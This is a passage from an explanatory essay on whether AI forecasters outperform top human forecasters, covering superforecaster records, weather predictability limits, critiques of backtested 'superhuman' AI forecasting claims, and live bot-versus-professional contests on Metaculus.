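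The researchers give an example of bad luck. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone, though it is hard to see how skill could have helped.

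If the best forecasters were near the limit, their scores should be close together. Group scores were close in the 2022 tournament, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual experts and superforecasters still made avoidable errors. They did not beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend, and pooling their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The pooled forecasts did not beat the algorithm either. This might suggest a limit, but many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which favoured the algorithm.

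### The moving record

The AI Futures Project's other argument is that the forecasters considered the best have changed over time, from pundits to superforecasters to teams. The group also cites the algorithms that Metaculus developed around 2015 to weight forecasts, and Squiggle, a tool for building probabilistic models.

Pundits are a poor starting point for this series. Hardly anybody had scored their forecasts before Tetlock's first large test, which showed that their reputation was little guide to their accuracy. Superforecasters, elite teams and extremised pooling then all came out of one project within a few years. Progress seems to have come more in a burst, once forecasts were being scored, than steadily over four decades.

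In the middle weeks of the second year, training improved the score of people working alone by 0.015. Working in teams improved it by a further 0.04, and superforecaster teams were better by another 0.045. These steps are not equally demanding, since selecting the top 2%, who then update their forecasts about five times as often, is a much stronger measure than a 45-minute lesson. Still, the larger gains from the other two steps show that the small effect of training did not mean forecasters were near a limit.

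Later gains are less clear. Pooling algorithms added little to superforecasters' accuracy, and the superforecasters' market was no more accurate than the pooled crowd. The star team Samotsvety seems to beat ordinary professionals, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the track record behind the highest estimate of its lead is "something of an advertisement". This pattern is roughly what one would expect if forecasters were near a limit, but also if few people were working on new methods.

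Narayanan and Kapoor already allow humans teams, training and simple tools in their prediction, so the AI Futures Project can't cite those advances as evidence against it. A writer in 1980 who said pundits were near the limit in forecasting would have been wrong within decades, but the same claim about trained teams with simple tools would still be defensible. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference between a team of ten professionals and the ten best forecasting bots was small enough to be due to chance.

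### Forecasts of AI progress

Top forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which is better evidence of avoidable error. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%.

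If the four results had been independent and the superforecasters' probabilities correct, all four would have happened together about once in 32,000 tries. But the results were related, because faster progress in general would raise all the scores at once. The four misses may therefore amount to little more than one surprise, which even a perfect forecaster would sometimes have.

The later misses are harder to explain that way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on one hard coding test by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but it reached 53% a year early.

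The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved one. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, sometimes break down.

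One event that was given a 5% chance proves little, since such events should happen one time in twenty. The wording of the question may matter too. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that because of this rule he gave a similar question 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. In December 2026 the prizes were still unclaimed, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). If the summer question used the same rule, 5% was not too low. But a two-year delay can't explain why the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey, which Todd cites, expected such a solution around 2054.

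Some forecasts about AI have been accurate, while others have been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 points. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

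Still, at least part of the error was avoidable, because in 2022 the experts put more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters on the actual outcome. Todd also identifies two mistakes behind his own forecasts. He had assumed that progress would fall back halfway to its older, slower trend, and he had not realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both.

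The same participants, however, were too optimistic about green technology in 2022. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. A general rule to expect faster technological progress would therefore not have worked, and forecasters had to understand AI in particular to remove the error in their AI forecasts.

This is evidence against the general idea that top human forecasters have almost no avoidable error left, but weaker evidence against the prediction itself, which is about geopolitical events. It also doesn't follow that AI forecasters will do better, since Alexander says they have underestimated AI progress every year, as the humans have.

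## What weather forecasting shows about limits to prediction

Comparing political forecasters with one another can't show where the limit is, because nobody knows what a perfect forecaster would score. Meteorologists can estimate their limit because they know the equations that govern the atmosphere. They run a forecast twice from slightly different starting points and see how soon the two runs diverge. They have argued since the 1960s about where the limit lies, while their forecasts have moved steadily towards it. Arvind Narayanan and Daniel Reeves have both used the weather as a comparison when arguing that the limit on forecasting is low.

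### How errors grow

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, starts from an estimate of the conditions in each, and calculates how they will change. The estimate is always slightly wrong, and the error grows. Using round figures, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wrote in *Climatic Predictability* (1975) that temperature forecasts will be off by about one degree after a day or so, and that the error will then double every three days. At that rate, it reaches 2 degrees on day 4, 4 degrees on day 7 and 8 degrees on day 10.

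The doubling has to slow down eventually, since a forecast can hardly be worse than picking a day at random from the season's usual weather. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, describes the slowdown with the equation

dE/dt = aE − bE²

Here E is the error, a is the growth rate of small errors, and b determines where growth stops. If a random pick would be off by 8 degrees, an error of 1 degree on day 1 grows to 1.8 degrees on day 4, 2.9 on day 7, 4.3 on day 10 and 5.9 on day 14, when the forecast is only a little better than a random pick.

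In 1969 Lorenz argued that forecasters cannot push the limit back indefinitely by reducing the starting error. Palmer (2024) explains why in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. A storm system contains clouds, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors in the position of the storm double in about three days, errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. If all errors doubled in about three days, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by about three days. But the small, faster-growing errors spread to larger scales and spoil the forecast of the storm.

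Suppose a model gives good forecasts for 7 days, and its owners buy a computer that can halve the size of the boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale double twice as fast, they gain only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days. Even after infinitely many halvings, the total is

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

People usually associate the butterfly effect with a simpler system of equations that Lorenz published in 1963. In that system, a forecast can stay good for any chosen length of time if the starting error is small enough. The 1969 argument is much more pessimistic because it implies a fixed forecast horizon for any error above zero. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether this follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, and that the question was related to the Millennium Prize Problem about them. The proof that OpenAI's agents have since found doesn't establish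 how fast errors grow in ordinary weather.

### The two-week figure

The usual figure of two weeks is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that small errors doubled in about five days in the most realistic model then available. From this they extrapolated a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. Other estimates from the 1960s were nearer three weeks. *Exploring the Origin* treats the two-week limit as a reasonable extrapolation from early models, not as fundamental physics, and compares it to Moore's law, a rule of thumb about the growth of computing power.

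Estimates of the doubling time have also changed. Lorenz lists estimates of four days from his 28-variable model in 1965, five days from Charney's group and three days from a more detailed model in 1969. His 1982 estimate was 2.4 days. He worried that the estimates would keep falling as models became more realistic, leaving less room for improvement than the older models implied.

The two-week limit also applies to only one kind of forecast, roughly that of the weather at a given place on a given day. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, about a month for large weather patterns and about a season for anomalies in the global circulation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997. Such forecasts are possible because, as Lorenz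 explained, sea temperatures change slowly and may shift the odds of a cold winter even when nobody can say which days will be cold.

### Forty years of approaching the limit

In 1982 Lorenz also estimated how much forecasts could still improve. He took 100 days of ECMWF forecasts and compared pairs for the same day that started one or more days apart. The rate at which they diverged showed how fast errors would grow if the model described the atmosphere perfectly. He then compared the forecasts with the actual weather and found that errors grew faster. The difference between the two rates showed how much forecasts could improve. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

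Progress since then has been slow and steady. Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day per decade: a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. At that rate, the three-day gain that Lorenz thought possible would have taken about thirty years. WeatherNation's *Predictability Limit* describes later work by Fuqing Zhang of Penn State, who put the limit at about two weeks on average, with reliable forecasts already reaching nine or ten days. Zhang expected new technology to add another four or five days over the coming decades.

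### What machine learning added

Until recently, the best forecasts came from solving the equations of physics. Machine-learning models instead use about 40 years of past weather to learn how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, produces a single forecast this way. Its GenCast, published in 2024, produces many possible forecasts, which users can use to estimate probabilities.

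Experts had long doubted that weather could be forecast from data alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed a method that searches the past for a day almost identical to today and copies what came next. Neural networks learn more general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another. The estimate therefore gave forecasters very little information about what a different method could do with the same records.

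ECMWF began operating its own machine-learned system, AIFS, in February 2025 with one forecast per run, and in July added a version that produces many. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the centre's physics model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, AIFS can forecast up to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. It also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better, though it tends to underestimate their strength, and its grid boxes are 31 kilometres wide, compared with 9 for the physics model. A 2026 upgrade added snow cover and ocean waves, and ECMWF says the new version forecasts both better than the physics model does.

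In a talk at ECMWF, Haiden (2026) puts the physics model's improvement in forecasting temperature near the ground at about 1% a year, and the additional gain from AIFS at 10 to 15%. The new method therefore delivered about a decade's worth of progress at once. Large, well-funded teams had been refining the old method for decades, but they had not reached the limit of what could be predicted. Still, the gain is only a day or so of lead time, much smaller than the gap between chess programs and grandmasters.

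### Skill beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They asked whether a better estimate of the current weather would allow good forecasts much further ahead. Starting from the standard estimate for a given date, they ran the machine-learning model GraphCast forward and compared its forecast with what had happened. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would reduce the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times over gradually longer periods.

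They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. The error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecasts over 32 days. These forecasts remained useful by the conventional standard for 27.5 days and detectably better than the ordinary ones for 33 days. The changes to the starting estimates were no larger than the errors such estimates usually contain.

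This method can't forecast next month's weather because it needs that weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that starting conditions exist from which the model stays close to reality for a month. Most of the changes to the starting conditions were specific to each date, and applying the average change to every forecast reduced the error by only 1 to 2%.

The result is also hard to interpret, because the changes might have corrected mistakes in the estimate of the weather or compensated for mistakes in GraphCast. To find out which, the researchers gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model with a different design. Pangu-Weather's error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference but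 probably not all of it.

Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the doubt more serious. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. We therefore can't tell from the original improvement how much of the error came from the starting conditions. They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This reduced the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, so the method may yet separate errors in the starting conditions from errors in the model.

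Critics' more basic objection is that machine-learned models may not reproduce the growth of small errors that causes the limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this in 2023 by making the starting errors a thousand times smaller. By Palmer's account, the tiny errors grew rapidly in a physics model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds that four newer systems, including GenCast and the version of AIFS that produces many forecasts, also reproduce the rapid early growth poorly.

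Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They also trained models to predict the past from the present, and the results were useful up to 6.5 days back. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and tiny errors grow rapidly when a calculation runs backwards. They then compared versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much more like they do in physics models, but forecasts were useful for only 2 days. These models seem to forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without the errors those motions create.

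Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, not with another run of the same model. They argue that if small errors always ruined forecasts after two weeks, no starting point could have produced a good forecast for a month. They suspect that small errors affect large weather patterns only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some support, finding that large-scale errors may often limit storm forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest scales.

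The reply is weaker because the method adjusts millions of numbers until the forecast fits a month whose weather is already known. Some of that month's chance events could therefore have ended up in the starting conditions. The result is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is a firm limit for large weather patterns, but it does not establish a limit of 30 days.

### From weather to world events

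Narayanan and Reeves make their comparisons with the weather a year ahead and a month ahead, when hardly anyone can predict a particular day, with or without a computer. At five days, the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. The first moderately successful computer forecast, in 1950, covered 24 hours, and reliable forecasts now reach nine or ten days. The atmosphere was just as chaotic in 1950, so chaos can limit prediction while leaving people without powerful computers very far from that limit.

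In *Import AI 414*, Clark summarises a study by Charles Yang of the same history. Yang found that more powerful computers allowed more detailed and realistic weather models, and that governments needed access to such computers to benefit. Clark uses the study to discuss AI policy rather than the limits of prediction, but the first finding counts against citing weather as a case where extra computation gains little.

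Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that politics offers much less to compute. Weather models solve known equations at about half a billion points at each time step, as Bauer and colleagues describe, using satellite data from the whole globe. Nobody has equations for how a coalition government behaves. Weather forecasters also find out every day how well they did, while political forecasters wait much longer. Machine-learned weather models don't solve the equations, but they learn from records of past weather that physics models helped to reconstruct. World politics has no comparable record, so it may be much harder for an AI to improve on human forecasters in that field.

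The same differences weaken the claim that humans are already near the limit. Lorenz could estimate the room for improvement because he could compare runs of a model that resembled the atmosphere. No one can rerun an election campaign with one small change and see how far the results diverge. Even with such models, meteorologists disagree about whether the limit for predicting large weather patterns is two weeks or more than four. Estimates of the limit in geopolitics have to rely on much weaker evidence, such as how similar different forecasters' scores are.

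Unlike political parties and generals, storms also don't react to forecasts, so we can't learn from the weather record whether such reactions put the limit on political forecasting close to what humans already achieve.

Weather forecasters have a useful measure of progress, which is how much earlier a new method reaches the accuracy of the old one. By this measure, the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters were weeks ahead of untrained people working alone. An AI's lead over the best human teams might be a day or several months, and the difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding when to evacuate an embassy.

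## Claims of superhuman AI forecasting and how they were checked

Developers announced that AI had overtaken human forecasters well before there was good evidence for it. The best-known announcement came on 8 September 2024 from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation led by Dan Hendrycks. The election forecaster Nate Silver had recently guessed that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away. The center answered with FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot whose name plays on that of Silver's old website, FiveThirtyEight.

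### FiveThirtyNine

The bot was GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, following a set of instructions. It searched the news, summarised the facts, weighed reasons for and against, adjusted for journalists' tendency to favour bad news, and gave a probability within seconds.

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known, a method called backtesting. They believed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and they restricted the bot's searches to articles published before a set date, so that it would know only what human forecasters had known. The bot was 87.7% accurate (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The developers called this superhuman because crowds generally beat individuals.

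Even taken at face value, these figures show a tie. The Brier scores were just as close. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, gives 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd. The bot's lead also depended on a statistical correction for poor calibration. Without it, the bot scored 0.0999 and lost. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* suggests that a fair test would apply the same correction to the crowd. (FutureSearch sells AI forecasts itself, and declared the conflict of interest.)

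Critics soon found more serious problems. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic tested a question from the announcement, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The critic limited a Google search to dates before October 2023, but the first result, an article dated August 2022, contained updates from April 2024. The critic later conceded that the bot's code checked for tags showing when an article had last changed, but doubted that the tags were reliable.

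Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, found that GPT-4o could name the speaker of the US House of Representatives elected in late October 2023, and that election was the subject of one of the test questions. He then ran the bot on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. It scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. The new questions were evidently harder, since the crowd did worse too, but the bot had previously tied with the crowd and now clearly trailed it, by about as much as it led somebody who always answers 50%. Halawi published this only as an informal thread, and one LessWrong commenter wanted another person to repeat the test before trusting it.

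The four-page technical report also gave very little detail about how the 177 questions were chosen. Some of the bot's answers made no sense. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), Scott Alexander asked it whether Próspera, a small private city in Honduras, would have 1,000 residents in 2027, and whether it would have 100,000 in 2028. The bot answered 35% both times. Such mistakes don't suggest superhuman judgement, though a bot could make them and still do well on ordinary news questions.

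The developers said they had screened out leaked information more carefully than critics assumed. They had also written in the announcement that "superhuman" meant about as accurate as a crowd, not better in every respect. The LessWrong version of the announcement introduces FiveThirtyNine simply as "an AI forecasting bot". Metaculus staff offered to pay the computing costs of anyone who entered a bot of this kind in their live contests.

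FutureSearch found weak comparisons in other papers from 2024. One of them used 31 questions and counted two groups of forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd in that study scored 0.19, so a person who answered 50% every time, which scores 0.25, would have counted as equally good.

GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so its failures are weak evidence of what AI forecasters can do in 2026. But developers still use backtests, and the same faults can inflate the scores of much better systems.

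### Why tests on past questions mislead

Developers like backtests because they give a score the same day, while a live test can take months or years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how backtests go wrong. The most familiar problem is leakage, where information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model.

Search engines are a common source of information from after the cutoff date. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars on old articles may show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

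A bot asked to forecast, as of September 2024, whether the group will win might reasonably answer 2%, since there are hundreds of nominees. The group did win, so that forecast scores 0.98² = 0.9604. If the bot finds the misdated page and answers 95%, it scores 0.05² = 0.0025. In a test of 177 questions, this one page improves the bot's average score by 0.9579 ÷ 177, or about 0.0054, which is three times FiveThirtyNine's lead over the crowd. A leak about a less surprising event can also outweigh the whole lead. If a leaked clue raises a forecast from 30% to 90% for something that happened, the average improves by about 0.0027.

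A filter can discard articles that contain obvious later information, but it can't correct the ranking of search results, which reflects what people found interesting afterwards. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently. These pages may have been genuine, but a bot that reads them gets a hint about the pandemic. The ranking could also favour articles whose predictions came true.

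Developers can measure some of this leakage. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system that slightly outperformed superforecasters in a backtest, scoring 0.108 to their 0.111 (lower is better), and reports leaks in 1.65% of search results. If a bot reads 20 results for each question and the leaks are independent, about 28% of questions will have at least one. The share of questions compromised is probably lower, since leaks tend to cluster on particular questions and many don't reveal the answer. The developers also ran a live test against market prices, but acknowledged that its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

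The model's memory is another source of leakage. Developers publish a date after which a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but they don't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. GPT-4o's first answer to Paleka and colleagues was that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When they told it that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed a November visit beforehand. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve the problem. The Metaculus review cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to feign ignorance. Using only events from after the model's release is safer, but it leaves few questions for a new model.

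A model can sometimes infer the answer to a backtest question even if no later information has leaked to it. For example, in 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the tester already knows the result. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, needed no real forecasting for reasons like this.

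Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Someone writing in October would be unlikely to ask that, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues showed that even weak statistical classifiers could exploit such patterns to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same set correctly.

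A bot can also match human forecasters by finding and repeating their forecasts, even in live tests. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, uses questions that are still open, and half of them come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, measures how much seeing the market price helps. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better, always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, slightly better than the models did when they could see it.

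Dominus found that as of August 2026, none of 527 entries convincingly beat the market price after allowing for the number of entries. Those entries included the median forecast of the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. The result therefore doesn't favor humans over AI, but it makes a tie between them less informative, because both started from the same good answer. Paleka and colleagues propose openly giving every forecaster the crowd's estimate and scoring only how much they improve on it.

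Luck is also a problem when there are few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random noise beats a perfect forecaster 24% of the time on a set of 50 questions.

Adding questions helps less if their answers depend on the same event. Suppose 40 questions about 2025 all depend on a presidential election with even odds. A calibrated bot answers 50% to each and scores 0.25. An overconfident bot assumes that one party will win and gives 90% to everything that would follow. It scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so its average is much worse, at 0.41, but it still finishes ahead half the time. If ten overconfident bots enter and five back each party, five of them will beat the calibrated bot whoever wins. People do this deliberately. The winner of a 2022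 forecasting contest admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Nobody has shown that current AI systems do this, but a leaderboard with hundreds of entries can reward overconfidence even if nobody intends it.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove these faults inflated any particular result. Backtests are also useful for things like comparing two versions of the same bot. According to the Metaculus review, some developers who used them with strict cutoff dates went on to do well in live contests, but so did developers who ran no backtests.

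### Profits as evidence

By 2026 some developers were citing profits instead of test scores as evidence of their bots' skill. A bot that bets on open questions can't look up the answers, and its owner loses money if it is wrong. Alexander's July 2026 article in Astral Codex Ten reports two such claims, both from startup founders he met at a conference. One said that his company's bot, Preseen, had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where customers bet on future events. The other was from FutureSearch, which had criticized claims of superhuman AI forecasting in 2024. The company said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising and falling shares so that its returns don't depend on the market as a whole. It also claimed similar success on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket.

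These are the founders' own accounts, though Alexander believes them. Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi result. At fair odds, no betting strategy can turn $35 into $2 million with probability above 35 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. Kalshi may have enough customers for one to be that lucky, but it would be a strange coincidence if that customer had also built a forecasting bot. If the account is accurate and the founder added no further money, the bot almost certainly did something well.

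The stock market claim is easier to explain by luck, as Alexander acknowledges. If the yearly returns of such a portfolio have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a manager with no skill would come out 25 points ahead about one year in ten. Among twenty startups with no skill, about two could report such a result after a year, and the others would probably not present theirs at a conference.

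Even where luck is unlikely, profit doesn't measure accuracy the way a Brier score does, because a trader chooses which questions to answer. Suppose a bot finds obvious pricing mistakes in 5 markets out of 100 and is a mediocre forecaster in the other 95. It can bet only on those 5 and make money, even though its forecasts for all 100 would score worse than the market's.

Trading profits also depend on speed and volume. If a court publishes a ruling and the price takes ten minutes to react, a program that reads the ruling in seconds can profit without forecasting anything. Alexander points out that a skilled human may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out what to bet, and can then put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Alexander asked the Preseen founder whether he could repeat his success. The founder said no,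 because his bot had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar bots were now competing for the rest. This suggests that much of the bot's profit came from careless pricing that a good human forecaster might also have spotted with enough time.

Some markets have such a wide gap between offers to buy and sell that they barely provide a forecast to beat. A professional high-frequency trader, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, describes a market where the best offer to buy implies a 20% chance and the best offer to sell implies 80%. Someone who offers to buy at 30% and sell at 50% might profit from the difference with only a rough idea of the true chance. The commenter also lists costs that reduce profits, including fees and the risk that the exchange interprets a question unexpectedly. Because of these costs, a bot that is only slightly more accurate than the market may earn nothing,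 so steady profits after costs are better evidence of forecasting skill than a narrow win on a benchmark.

Neither claim is directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because most people who bet on Kalshi or trade shares are not trained forecasters. Alexander himself thinks the best human forecasters probably beat the stock market too.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, replied to Alexander in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the excitement went well beyond what anyone had measured. That criticism is fair to the profit stories but less fair to Alexander's overall verdict that the best humans and the best bots were too close to tell apart.

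An audited trading record would be much stronger evidence than a founder's account. It would have to cover every account the company had run, including those that lost money, and list the time, price and size of each trade, so that an outsider could distinguish forecasting from fast reactions to news. Paleka and colleagues also ask for results by topic, which would show whether a bot had made its money on elections or on basketball, and by how far in advance each forecast was made.

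### What a sound claim needs

A claim that AI forecasts better than humans is sound only if the forecasts were recorded before anyone knew the answers. The humans should answer the same questions at the same time, with access to the same news and prices. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with superforecasters who made their forecasts in 2024, and has to adjust statistically for the difference in time. Any correction applied to the AI's probabilities should also be available for the humans' probabilities.

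The test should use a measure that rewards honest probabilities. Accuracy doesn't if it counts any forecast on the right side of 50% as correct, because 51% and 99% then earn the same credit. The test should include at least several hundred questions from more than one period, so that no single election decides the result. The developers should also say how many versions of the bot they tried.

The choice of questions and opponents determines what a bot's win would mean. FutureSearch would call a bot superhuman if it consistently beat the crowd on many randomly chosen questions from a good forecasting site. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, a bot would have to beat trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events. A benchmark's subject labels can mislead readers about which skills it tests. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of ForecastBench questions in which 3,220 out of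 6,402 came from a single database of armed conflicts. Most of those asked, in a few standard forms, whether violence in some region would increase. A bot could do well on them by extending recent trends and still be poor at judging whether two governments will sign a ceasefire.

Such a test takes months, and developers now release new models every few weeks, so they have usually replaced the tested system by the time the results are in.

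## Live contests between AI systems and top human forecasters

Two organisations have run live forecasting tests long enough to compare several generations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone, and FutureEval, which includes matches between bots and professional forecasters. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about level with top humans in all three.

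A live contest rules out hindsight by collecting forecasts before the event. In *WorldCup Arena*, for example, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading language models about each match of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff, over 39 days. They let the models search the web, since no page could yet contain the result.

### FutureEval

Metaculus' overview of its *FutureEval* project describes a leaderboard for standard language models, tournaments for bots, and human forecasts to compare them with. The main bot tournament takes place every four months and has $50,000 in prizes. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Metaculus picks these forecasters for their records on its site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

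*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions between January and April, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, chosen mostly at random. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see these forecasts or discussions. They forecast in the last 90 minutes of the three days, so they may have had slightly more recent news than professionals who finished early.

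In the main comparison, a team of ten bots competes against the ten professionals. Metaculus picks the bots that rank highest on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't qualify through luck on the questions both groups answered. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus's professional forecasters resemble the trained human teams in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they may have better tools. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. If Metaculus's professionals do too, the bots face stronger opponents than the teams in the prediction.

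Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score, which for a yes-or-no question is

score = 100 × ln(b ÷ h)

Here b is the probability the bots gave to what happened, h is the probability the humans gave to it, and ln is the natural logarithm. A negative score means the humans did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the humans give it 70%. The bots score −15 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the bots will lose about 2 points on average.

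This score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the bots give an event 1%, the humans give it 10%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points. In a match of 99 questions, that single mistake lowers their average by 2.3 points.

The table shows the bot team's average in each season when Metaculus reports a match against professionals. If the 95% interval includes zero, the difference between the teams could easily be due to luck. The summer 2026 interval is a rough calculation from the p-value Wilson reports.

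| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
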